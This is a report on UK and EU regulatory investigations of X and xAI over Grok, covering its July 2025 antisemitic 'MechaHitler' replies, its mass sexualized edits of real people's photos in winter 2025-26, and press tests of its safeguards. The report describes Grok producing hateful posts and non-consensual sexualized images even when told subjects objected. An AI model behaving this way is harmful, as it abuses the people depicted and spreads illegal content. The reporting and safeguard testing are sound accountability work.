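# Regulatory exposure of the merged xAI and X over Grok outputs on the platform

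## How Grok works inside X, and the two incidents that drew regulators

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, the artificial-intelligence company that Elon Musk set up in 2023. It answers questions, writes text and makes or edits pictures. People can use Grok in its own app and on its own website. It also runs inside X, the social network once called Twitter, where it has an account and publishes posts that other users see. Its presence on X has brought Grok under laws that legislators wrote with social networks in mind, chiefly Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 and the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA). Both require online services to deal with the risk of illegal material spreading among their users, and a picture that Grok posts on X spreads in the same way as one posted by a person.

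Two incidents led to regulatory investigations. In July 2025, Grok published antisemitic replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler". From late December 2025, users had it edit photographs of real women, and some of children, into sexualized pictures. Grok posted about 200,000 of these publicly each day, according to the lower of two published estimates. By the end of January 2026, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and the European Commission had opened cases on X.

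### Who makes Grok and who runs X

xAI and X were separate companies until xAI bought the network in an all-stock deal, which Fortune (2026) puts at $33 billion. The purchase took effect on 28 March 2025, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document in which Musk's rocket company described itself to future shareholders. SpaceX then bought xAI, and X with it, as of 2 February 2026. Musk controlled the businesses on both sides of both deals. SpaceX's own shares began trading on Nasdaq on 12 June 2026, as Gioino (2026) reported, so Grok's legal troubles now also belong to outside shareholders.

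xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). Chu (2026) reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* that Musk said in October that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence". Both incidents occurred, and the British and European cases opened, while the company was still called xAI.

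xAI makes the model, and separate companies under the same owner provide the network. X Corp. provides it in the United States, and an Irish company, X Internet Unlimited Company (XIUC), provides it to users in the EU and the UK. A European or British duty on the provider of a social network therefore falls on XIUC, even where a sister company built the software that produced the offending post.

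### From a request to a public post

When someone posts a photograph on X, another user can reply, tag @Grok and add a question or an instruction. The model receives that request along with the surrounding posts and the photograph, and produces a written answer or an edited image. The @Grok account publishes the result as a reply. Everyone who can read the thread can see the reply, repost it, or tag @Grok again with a further request.

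Users could have Grok sexualize a photograph without the involvement of the person in it. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that one woman found a sexualized picture of herself and posted "Immediately delete this" on 5 January 2026. An editor could not realistically have reviewed such images before they became public. At the peak that month, users were having Grok undress people in its public answers thousands of times an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

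In the standalone app or website, Grok shows its answer to the same request only to the user, and nobody else sees it unless that user shares it. An image made there can still harm someone, and making it can still be a crime in some countries, but the software itself has not published it.

The division between X and the standalone Grok products only roughly matches the division between public and private use. "Grok on X" includes both public replies and a chat window where a user talks to Grok alone, so a restriction on the @Grok account need not affect the chat window. Material from Grok's own website can also reach X as a link.

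SpaceX presents Grok and X as one business. In its filing, it counted about 550 million monthly users across the two at the end of March 2026. About 117 million of them had used Grok's AI features, up from 89 million at the end of December, though those figures combine use inside X with use of the standalone products. SpaceX calls X a "foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI. Regulators were worried about distribution in the winter of 2025–26, while the trouble of July 2025 had more to do with the data.

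### The "MechaHitler" posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok began replying to users on X with antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". Gizmodo's *'MechaHitler' Is SpaceX's Problem Now* traces the posts to an update in which the company tried to correct what Musk had called a "center-left bias".

xAI gave a more detailed explanation in a public apology on 12 July 2025. It blamed a change to the code that sits between X and the model and prepares each request for @Grok. The change, xAI said, had brought old instructions back into use. One told the bot to be blunt and not to mind offending people who were politically correct. Another told it to pick up the tone and context of the post it was answering and reflect them in the reply. A third asked it to answer as a human would and to keep things engaging.

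Because those instructions told Grok to match the tone of the posts above a request in a public thread, they could also lead it to match an extremist's tone. xAI said the instructions had made Grok give weight to earlier posts in the thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused or answered responsibly. Grok's reply then became part of the thread and could serve as context for the next request.

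xAI said the faulty code was live for 16 hours. It said it had removed the code and reworked the system around it, and that it would publish the new standing instructions for the @Grok account.

The posts were public, but outsiders have only xAI's word for the 16-hour figure, the revived instructions and the internal experiments that it said identified the lines responsible. The same is true of its most reassuring claim, that the fault lay outside the underlying model, which xAI also sells to other businesses. That claim may well be true, since it fits the way public replies work, but the posts alone cannot show whether a better-trained model would have ignored the same instructions. The European Commission put its own questions to X about Grok's output in 2025 and later pursued the subject in its DSA case.

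### The image edits of winter 2025–26

In late December 2025, X added a Grok feature that let users edit a picture with one click (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*; Digital Watch, *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images*). Nudification software, which removes the clothes from people in photographs, had existed for years on obscure websites. The new feature made something similar available under every picture on a large social network, where each result encouraged more requests.

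The number of images Grok posted on X rose sharply from 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days. It posted more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. Conger and colleagues took these figures from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. The feature was only days old when Musk posted, so the counts cannot separate the effect of his post from the effect of the feature's release.

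By 2 January Grok had published images of minors in minimal clothing, apparently against xAI's own rules, and some had since been removed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). A widely shared "apology" for one such image, dated to 28 December, appeared under Grok's name and described a failure in safeguards. But a user had asked Grok to write it, and xAI had not issued it, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out. Because a language model will write an apology on request whether or not anyone at the company has looked into the matter, the text is only weak evidence of what happened and does not show xAI's position.

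xAI and X brought in restrictions in stages.

- **8–9 January 2026.** X limited image creation through Grok to paying users. The number of images fell sharply. The limit was leaky, however: The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that people without a subscription could still edit pictures. It also did nothing about what a paying user could ask for, as Futurism noted.
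- **14 January.** X said it would no longer let anyone prompt the @Grok account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". This applied to subscribers as well.
- **The same week.** X announced blocking by country, so that Grok would refuse to make such images in places where the law forbids them. The company did not say which places those were.

The January rules for the @Grok account did not apply to the standalone app and website. Conger and colleagues found that both still let users generate sexual content in private, and PBS reported the same about the standalone image tool, Grok Imagine. On X, the account now largely ignored requests for bikini edits but still produced some other revealing edits.

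### How many images, and of what

The *New York Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) each tried to measure the surge in Grok outputs while it was still news. CCDH is a British non-profit that campaigns against online abuse. Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

| | Conger and colleagues | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
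| Period | 31 December – 8 January | 29 December – 8 January |
| Images Grok posted on X | more than 4.4 million | about 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1–7 January | random sample of 20,000 |
| What counted | sexualized images of women | sexualized images of women, men or children |
| Share | at least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The *Times* used one AI model to find women in its images and another to judge whether each image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. CCDH also used AI to sort its sample and manually reviewed images of people who appeared to be under 18. Its sample included only images that Grok had posted publicly on X, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), so the study does not cover private use.

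CCDH extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH counted 12,995 sexualized images in the sample, including 101 that appeared to show children. Grok had posted about 4.62 million images in all, so each image in the sample represents roughly 231 on X. Multiplying the counts by that ratio gives 3,002,712 sexualized images, including 23,338 that appeared to show children.

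The method is not precise enough to justify those final digits. Sampling error is small for the larger figure, perhaps 30,000 images either way. The smaller figure rests on only 101 images, and the usual formula for sampling error gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Misclassified images would add to that error, and it is hard to judge a stranger's age in an edited image.

CCDH counted a picture as sexualized if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Many images could meet that definition without breaking any law. CCDH also cautioned that it had not examined the original photographs or the prompts, or established whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. If an adult asked for a swimsuit version of her own photograph,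 the total would include it. The 3 million is therefore an estimate of all sexualized pictures, an unknown share of which people made of others against their will.

The same care applies to the figure of 23,000 images, because "appearing to show children" is a reviewer's judgement about age. Whether an image is legally child sexual abuse material (CSAM) depends on what it depicts, and the law differs between countries. No court or regulator had ruled on CCDH's 101 images.

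Even so, the estimates are hard to dismiss, because two teams using different methods each put the total at well over a million sexualized images in less than two weeks. For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite academic research on Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual imagery of real people, which held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. That number is far smaller, though the counts are not directly comparable because a video takes more work to make than a still image.

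Musk replied that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok, a statement that Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) quoted in April. His statement and CCDH's figure of 23,000 could both be accurate, although people often assume that one must be false. Musk referred only to naked images that he knew of, while CCDH's category includes images of children in underwear or swimwear. If both are accurate, his denial does not address most of the complaint.

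### Testing the restrictions

Did the January measures work? On the public account they clearly helped. Elsewhere the evidence is much worse for xAI.

Reuters ran the most careful of the press tests and published it in February 2026; the Irish Examiner carried the results in *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions and said the subjects had not consented. In the first round, on 14–16 January, Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had said the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the images were meant to degrade the person. In a second round, on 27–28 January, Grok produced sexualized images for 29 of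 43 prompts (67%).

With so few prompts, the drop from 82% to 67% could easily be chance rather than progress, and xAI did not tell Reuters whether it had changed anything between the rounds. The first round began on the day X announced its new rules, so some of its prompts may have reached Grok before the rules took effect, but that cannot explain the 67% rate in the second round.

Reuters gave identical or nearly identical prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. Grok returned a message calling the request inappropriate in only seven cases. When it otherwise failed to produce the requested image, it gave no answer, showed a generic error or generated an image of someone else, and Reuters could not always tell whether a safeguard was the cause.

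The test is limited as evidence against xAI. The reporters never asked for full nudity or explicit sex acts, the point at which some American laws begin to apply. They also found that the public @Grok account was producing sexualized pictures at a far lower rate than in early January. But they showed that the chatbot would still make such images in private for users who openly said that the person pictured objected.

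A reporter at The Verge got a similar result with photographs of himself. Grok removed his clothes for free in the app, on the website and in the chat window inside X, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. One person's test can't establish a failure rate, but it does show that the weakness exists on X itself, in private chats with Grok.

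By April, NBC News had found that Grok was still generating sexualized images in public, including of actors and pop stars, according to Reuters. This finding bears more directly on a social network's duties than the February test does, because the images had an audience. It shows that the curbs on public images had gaps, but not that the volume returned to January's level. X's safety team responded that the company prohibits users from making explicit deepfakes without consent and from using its tools to undress real people.

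In June WIRED found sexualized deepfakes of famous women still on Grok's website. The companies did not reply to questions about them, but the images and videos soon disappeared, and X took down the posts that linked to them, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Refusing new requests does not remove existing images, so that has to be done separately.

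The company gave its latest account of the safeguards on 23 November 2026, in response to lawsuits from Oregon and Virginia. *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) quotes its statement, which blamed users who had broken its terms and worked to get around its protections. The company said that it had promptly tightened those protections, and that they are designed to refuse requests for "explicit images of minors or real people". Reuters' reporters had needed no elaborate workaround in January. They told Grok outright that their subjects did not consent, and they did not ask for explicit images. A safeguard that worked as the company describes could still let through much of what CCDH counted.

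## Ofcom's investigation under the UK Online Safety Act

Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January 2026 into whether XIUC did enough to protect people in the UK from illegal material on X. This is a broader question than the one reporters tested, which was whether Grok would still sexualize a photograph. In early December the investigation was still open, and Ofcom had not announced any finding of a breach. It had also yet to publish the further update it aimed to give before the end of the year.

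### What the Act requires of X

The Online Safety Act covers "user-to-user services" such as X, on which one person can come across what another has posted. According to Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the provider of such a service must assess the risk of illegal content on it and take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering "priority" illegal content, which includes intimate image abuse and CSAM. The provider must also minimise how long such material stays up, take it down swiftly on learning of it, give users an easy way to report illegal content, and act on their complaints.

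These duties took effect in March 2025, about nine months before X added one-click image editing. They already applied when Grok published its antisemitic posts that July, but Ofcom opened this case over the images.

The risk assessment may be the most awkward duty for XIUC. A provider must update its assessment before making any significant change to its service, as Ofcom (2026) noted when it opened the case. If one-click editing was a significant change, XIUC should have reassessed the risks before the feature went live. Ofcom could check that largely from the company's own documents, but outsiders cannot. In its reply to a *Freedom of Information request* (2026), Ofcom explained that providers must complete an assessment but need not submit it unless Ofcom formally asks. It refused to say whether X had done so.

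Ofcom judges a platform's systems and does not order the removal of particular posts or accounts ("Ofcom is not a censor", it said in January). The platform has to decide whether a post breaks UK law. The Act requires proportionate measures rather than perfect ones, so one illegal picture on X doesn't prove a breach. But XIUC could still have broken the law by failing to prepare for such pictures, even if it deleted every one that users reported.

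### One image, made three ways

Parliament wrote the Act around people sharing content with each other, and chatbots fit it badly. Ofcom described the problem in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), about two weeks before the surge on X. A chatbot falls outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography.

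Much of a chatbot's output may fall outside the Act even when the chatbot itself is covered. In a statement of 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said that the Act does not generally cover images that a chatbot makes without searching the internet. The exceptions are images that users can share with other users and pornographic images, which the provider must put behind age checks.

Suppose a man uses Grok to edit an ordinary photograph of a colleague, without her consent, to show her in her underwear. The result meets the UK's legal definition of an intimate image.

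When a user asks @Grok on X for a picture, the account posts it as a public reply. Ofcom has treated such pictures as a matter for XIUC, and the law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026), considered Grok on X "clearly in scope". Another firm, Winston Taylor, was less sure how far the duties extend. They apply only to content that users generate, upload or share, and *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026) points out that posts from an account controlled by the provider are not user-generated. XIUC could try to argue that @Grok is such an account.

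The Act also addresses that argument by treating anything made "by means of software or an automated tool applied by the user" as the user's own. The man chose the photograph and specified the change, so it seems natural to treat the picture as his and Grok as his tool. It would be harder to call Grok a user's tool in the case of the "MechaHitler" posts, where it produced some of the offensive material without a user having asked for it. Many crimes also require intent, and Winston Taylor notes that the Act does not spell out whose state of mind counts when a bot produces the content. That question, too, is easier to resolve when a user has explicitly asked Grok to undress someone.

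If the user asks standalone Grok for the picture of his colleague, only he sees it. If Grok made it without searching the web, the Act's illegal-content duties do not apply and XIUC is not involved. If the picture is pornographic, xAI must use age checks to keep children from seeing such material, but that rule does not protect the colleague. By January, Ofcom had already fined one AI nudification site for lacking robust age checks.

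Much the same reasoning seems to apply to the private chat window inside X, where a reporter for The Verge had Grok digitally undress him. Ofcom said in its February statement that one-to-one exchanges with a chatbot fall outside the illegal-content duties unless the chatbot searches the internet or users share the result. Although X as a whole is a regulated service, not everything Grok makes there falls under the same rules.

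If a user makes the picture in standalone Grok and then uploads it to X, it becomes user-generated content, and Ofcom treats it the same way as a picture made by hand. XIUC must have systems to stop people from encountering it and to remove it quickly. xAI, whose software made the picture, still had no duty under the Act to refuse to make it.

This is why Ofcom targeted XIUC. It could investigate the company over the spread of the images on X, but said in February that it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images" by standalone Grok. Ofcom was still demanding answers from xAI and considering whether to investigate its age checks for pornography. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, therefore slightly overstates Ofcom's position when it summarizes it as a decision that xAI was outside the regulator's jurisdiction.

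### The case from January to October

Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users in the UK. X met the deadline, and xAI responded the same day. Ofcom quickly assessed the evidence and opened its formal investigation on 12 January. When X announced on 14 January that it was restricting the @Grok account, Ofcom welcomed the news but kept the case open, saying it still wanted to know what had gone wrong.

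Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information the week after it opened the investigation, and more requests followed. A company that answers one late, incompletely or inaccurately can expect a fine, whatever the outcome of the main case. On 4 February, the day after its statement on chatbots, Ofcom confirmed that it had sent neither X nor xAI a notice of contravention, the document in which it tells a company that it appears to have broken the law.

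Ofcom then ran its own tests in February and March. Its researchers used accounts and devices under Ofcom's control to record how X, and Grok on X, worked in practice, according to Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023), which it updates as its research changes. The tests gave Ofcom evidence that did not depend on X's answers. Ofcom did not describe the results in its October update to the case page.

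On 14 October Ofcom set aside the child protection part of its investigation, leaving the part on illegal content. It had found that, in certain circumstances, accounts X had not verified as belonging to adults could still access age-gated pornography on the platform. After Ofcom raised this, XIUC immediately changed its systems so that the age gates consistently block accounts that have not completed its age checks.

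Ofcom said the pornography problem was not directly related to the Grok scandal. Users would have encountered the gap only under specific conditions. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) also mentioned new restrictions on Grok that day but did not describe them, and the only change Ofcom reports on its case page is to the age gates.

Ofcom made no finding on whether XIUC met its duties to assess risks to children, to protect them, or to handle reports of content harmful to them. It said it might return to these duties if new information came to light. Separately from the investigation, it was also studying what child accounts see on X. The investigation now covers only whether XIUC met its duties on illegal content, including those on reports and complaints about such content. Ofcom said the narrower focus would help it finish in a timely way.

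### The remaining steps and the possible penalties

Ofcom is still gathering evidence. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that XIUC breached a duty, it must issue a provisional notice of contravention that sets out its view and the evidence. Ofcom can reach a final decision only after XIUC has had a full opportunity to reply. It could then order XIUC to take specific steps to comply or to remedy the harm, and could also fine it.

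The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of the provider's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The 10% limit therefore applies to any provider with more than £180 million of such revenue.

Ofcom's record suggests that the maximum fine is a poor guide to what it will impose. According to *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers under the Act by 6 October. The fines totalled just over £7 million, an average of about £230,000 each. Only two providers had paid, for a total of £135,000. But most of Ofcom's early cases involved small overseas sites, and Griffiths expects larger firms to be more likely to pay, partly because they tend to have UK assets that Ofcom can pursue.

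Ofcom would need a court order to block X. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, it can ask a court to make payment providers or advertisers withdraw from a site, or to make internet providers block it. The court may agree only if the order is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in the UK. Ofcom has said it is unlikely to seek such orders routinely, given their effect on freedom of expression.

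Because a block requires a continuing failure, each fix X makes weakens the case for one, even if Ofcom later concludes that X broke the law in January. NBC News' finding in April that Grok was still posting sexualized images would strengthen the case only if those images were illegal in the UK and X's systems for dealing with them fell short.

### Is Ofcom too slow?

On the first day of the investigation, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said that the public and the victims "will not accept any delay", as Roch Valley Radio's *Ofcom investigating X* reported. A day later, in *Probe of X's Grok tests UK online safety enforcement pace*, Figueiredo and Hersey (2026) doubted that delay could be avoided, citing the Act's reliance on risk assessments and how little anyone outside Ofcom learns about what happens to those assessments.

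Ofcom said in February that enforcement cases typically take months, and that a fair process was essential to ensure its decisions were "robust, effective, and that they stick". At the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) session on 20 October, Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, acknowledged a perception that the regulator was slow or legalistic, and thought it needed to communicate its work better. But he did not want it to take foolish risks with important legal cases, and he said that until Ofcom investigated, it did not know what Grok had done. He added that Ofcom's head of legal was in court that week, facing 50 lawyers from Meta, TikTok and X.

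Ofcom has good reason to be careful, because a company with that many lawyers will probably look for any flaw in a decision against it. But caution is a less convincing explanation for how long the investigation has taken. Nearly eleven months after opening it, Ofcom had not announced even a provisional view, the stage at which XIUC can respond in full. Ofcom also says it cannot give a running commentary on a live case, so outsiders cannot tell whether the time has gone on difficult law, slow answers from X or a shortage of staff.

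The powers that Parliament gave Ofcom may be a better target for criticism. A court can grant an interim order before an investigation ends, but Ofcom must show that a breach is likely and that the harm is too serious to wait. Griffiths told the Lords committee that, in practice, this takes about as much evidence as a full order. He suggested letting Ofcom apply once it has grounds to suspect a breach, if the matter is urgent and there is a risk of serious harm to the public interest.

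Griffiths also raised the bolder option of Parliament letting Ofcom itself require a company to take interim action in urgent cases, within limits and with safeguards, because court processes are slow. Nine days passed between Ofcom's first contact with X and the announcement that @Grok would stop undressing people. With this power, Ofcom could have tried to order a temporary halt during that time. But it would have had to act on suspicion, before it understood how the feature worked, and the safeguards would have to address that risk.

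Griffiths also suggested allowing orders against a service that has stopped breaking the rules but could easily start again, and against a company that refuses to pay a fine. These suggestions concern sites unlike X.

### The separate promises on hate and terrorism

Ofcom has also dealt with X on a separate matter, which news reports often cover alongside the Grok case. In December 2025 it began checking how the largest social networks handle reports of illegal hate and terrorist material, and on 15 May 2026 it accepted public commitments from X on the subject (Ofcom, 2026). Figueiredo (2026), in *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*, confirmed with the regulator that these commitments were separate from the Grok investigation, and they do not settle any part of it.

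X promised to review suspected hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of it within 48 hours. Both targets apply over three-month periods and only to posts people report through X's dedicated UK tool for illegal content. X also agreed to block UK access to a reported account if it finds that a banned terrorist organization runs it, to consult experts about its reporting system, and to send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year.

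The News International reported that X had met the speed targets by October. Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation* reported that Ofcom was still worried about how effectively X removed illegal material. These accounts are consistent because the targets measure how soon X reviews reported content, not whether it then makes the right decision. The commitments could in principle help with a repeat of the "MechaHitler" posts, if users reported them and they were illegal in the UK, but they don't address images that digitally undress people.

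### Changes to UK law since January

When the surge began, it was already a crime in the UK to share an intimate image of someone without consent, including an AI-generated one, but not to create such an image of an adult and keep it private. On 6 February 2026 the government brought into force an offence that covers both creating such an image and asking for one, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explained in *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). Someone who asks standalone Grok for such an image of a colleague now commits a crime even if they never show it to anyone. It was already illegal even to possess an intimate or sexual image of a child, whether real or artificial.

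The new offence applies to the person who makes the request. On 16 February the UK government promised to make all chatbot providers follow the Online Safety Act's illegal-content duties as well. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, partly fulfilled that promise by letting the secretary of state make regulations extending those duties to any internet service that can generate AI content. The regulations can also give Ofcom power to investigate and fine the providers. Ministers could use them to change what the Online Safety Act says about bots, which might settle the dispute over whose content an @Grok reply is.

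The new Act also requires companies to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a report and stop people from uploading it again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that new offences cover AI tools that generate intimate images or CSAM, and that companies as well as individuals can commit them. The CSAM offence concerns models "optimised" to produce such material, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet. That wording would seem to exclude a general-purpose model such as Grok, even if some users generated illegal images with it. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

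The power over chatbots has no effect until a minister uses it. The secretary of state must report to Parliament on progress by 31 December 2026, unless draft regulations are put before Parliament first. Without those regulations, someone who uses standalone Grok to digitally undress a colleague is breaking the law, but xAI has no duty under the Online Safety Act to refuse the request.

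## The European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act

On 26 January 2026, two weeks after Ofcom opened its case, the European Commission opened an investigation into Grok on X under the Digital Services Act (DSA). It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into the network. By early December 2026, it had not announced preliminary findings, in which it explains why it thinks a company has broken the law. The Commission had already fined X €120 million under the DSA in December 2025 for failings unrelated to Grok.

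### What X must do under the DSA

The DSA places its strictest duties on services that the Commission has designated as very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. X has had this status since April 2023. X (2025) reported an EU audience of more than 94 million a month in the public version of its third annual risk report.

Article 34 requires a very large online platform to assess its "systemic risks" every year. These include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, children and people's well-being. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks.

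The platform must also carry out an assessment before releasing any new function likely to have a critical impact on its risks, because a yearly check would miss a feature launched in between. Article 42 requires it to report the results to the Commission. Timing could decide this part of the case, because if one-click image editing was such a function, even a very good assessment written in mid-January would have come too late.

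The Digital Services Act's list of risks goes beyond illegal content, so the Commission does not have to work out how many of Grok's sexualized images broke a law. A picture that shows a woman in a bikini against her will may be legal in some member states, but large numbers of such pictures can still be a risk that X had to assess.

Article 34 of the DSA covers risks from a platform's service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems", as well as from the way people use the service. The drafters were not thinking of chatbots; they singled out algorithms that recommend posts and select advertisements. Yaşar (2026), in *Digital Services Act as AI governance*, nevertheless argued that Grok may well be a related system, since people can open it in a tab on X, summon it in a thread and post its pictures directly. Yaşar also cited recital 118 of the EU's AI Act, an explanatory passage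 that places AI models embedded in a very large platform under the DSA's risk rules.

The argument is open to challenge. The DSA does not define "related system", and as Yaşar noted, it was written for companies that carry other people's content. A platform that generates content itself is an awkward fit.

Under the Digital Services Act, X has to deal with illegal images circulating on its network, whoever made them. Whether it must also build safeguards into Grok depends on whether Grok counts as part of X or a related system, which is uncertain. Standalone Grok has not been designated under the Act, so X's duties probably do not cover a picture that never leaves the Grok app.

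In January, the Commission had few options besides the DSA, which gave it a way to reach Grok through X. heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* explained that the AI Act was not yet fully in force and that the Commission had itself proposed postponing some of the Act's rules.

### From the "MechaHitler" posts to a formal case

The Commission began asking about Grok before the image edits. On 19 September 2025 it sent X a request for information about Grok, including questions about the chatbot's antisemitic posts, according to the full press release republished by IT-Online. Such a request is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the Commission did not publish X's answers.

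When the image edits reached the news in January 2026, the Commission repeated that X must comply with the DSA, but by 14 January it had not confirmed any new investigation, as Yaşar noted. Critics accused the Commission of doing nothing, heise online reported.

The Commission opened its formal case on 26 January. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised" and had seriously harmed people in the EU. It named manipulated sexually explicit images, including some that might be CSAM. The Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks, and whether X submitted a report on Grok's functions before deploying them.

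It is less certain whether the case covers the July 2025 posts. The Commission mentioned them in its press release only as background to the September request. It could still pursue them, since illegal hate speech would count as "illegal content", but the concerns it stated in January were overwhelmingly about images.

On the same day, the Commission widened its investigation of X's recommender system, the software that chooses which posts each user sees. That investigation had been open since December 2023. It now also covered X's recently announced switch to a recommender based on Grok, in which Grok would rank posts but not write them. MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* pointed out that the two cases could connect, because a single bad output can reach a large audience if the recommender promotes pictures that Grok has made. The Commission did not claim that this had happened.

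When the Commission opened the case, national regulators lost their power to enforce the DSA over these suspected breaches, though the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is assisting because XIUC is based in Dublin. The Commission could also have imposed interim measures, forcing X to make changes before any final decision. According to heise online, it saw no need for immediate action in January because X had repeatedly tried to fix the problem. At the end of that month, reporters still got Grok to sexualize their photographs, though they were mostly testing private use.

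The Grok investigation has gone ten months without a preliminary finding, which other DSA cases suggest is normal. X's first case took seven months to reach preliminary findings and two years to reach a decision. The Commission opened its case against Meta in April 2024 but did not announce preliminary findings on scam advertisements until 3 December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The delay in the Grok case is therefore weak evidence of its likely outcome. However, the Commission promised in January to treat the investigation "as a matter of priority" and has not yet shown publicly what that meant.

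### Did X ever assess Grok?

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), published the same day as the Meta findings, summarizes a forthcoming study of X's risk reports. According to Vergnolle, none of X's three annual reports mentions Grok or assesses it as a risk. She examined the legal and technical ties between the two products and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. She also argues that X underestimated the risks and therefore failed to take precautions that matched them.

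None of the three reports mentions Grok, though this is less serious than it sounds. X submitted the first in September 2023, and the Commission dates Grok's deployment on X from 2024, so there was nothing to assess. The omission is much harder to excuse in the public version of the third report, which covers July 2024 to June 2025, when people on X could already use Grok to make text and images.

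In that report, X wrote that new generative AI models had made illegal AI-generated content more likely, and that such content "may then be disseminated on our Platform". X was describing content that came from elsewhere, and did not discuss the possibility that an AI account on its own network might make and post it.

X's public reports leave open whether it assessed the risks of Grok's functions before launching them. The period covered by the third report ended eight days before the "MechaHitler" posts and about six months before one-click editing, so the report could not have covered either. X said in the report that it assesses functions with a critical impact on systemic risks before launch. If it did so for image editing, it should have a document to show the Commission. heise online reported as fact that X had made no such assessment before adding Grok, but the Commission had said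 only that it would investigate whether X had done so.

Vergnolle next argues that Grok belongs to X or is related to it. Of the three variants of Grok that Vergnolle distinguishes, the argument is strong for the @Grok account and the chat window, and weakest for the standalone version. X might respond by pointing to its corporate structure. In May 2025 it told the Commission that X Corp. would operate independently of the company that makes Grok, and that XIUC alone would decide how to provide X in the EU. That defence would be hard to sustain, because the test under Article 34 is whether a system is related to the service, regardless of which subsidiary owns it. The Commission also described Grok in its January press release as a tool "developed by the provider of X".

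Vergnolle also criticizes X for classifying the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". X gave it that rating after taking its safeguards into account; without them, it rated the risk as high. The better objection is that one of the main safeguards compares uploads with a database of known abuse images, which will not include a picture that Grok has just made. X also listed other detection tools, though it redacted some of the details.

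X's section on gender-based violence supports Vergnolle's case better than the CSAM rating does. In that section, written in August 2025, X rated the remaining risk as medium and admitted that it had "no proactive enforcement" for non-consensual nudity. Four months later, it gave users a button that could produce such images.

Some of her other evidence needs more care. She writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 CSAM images, which treats CCDH's estimate as a legal finding. She also cites reporting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If true, that is alarming for a product with tens of millions of users, but the DSA sets no minimum staffing level, so the Commission would have to show that X's measures were inadequate.

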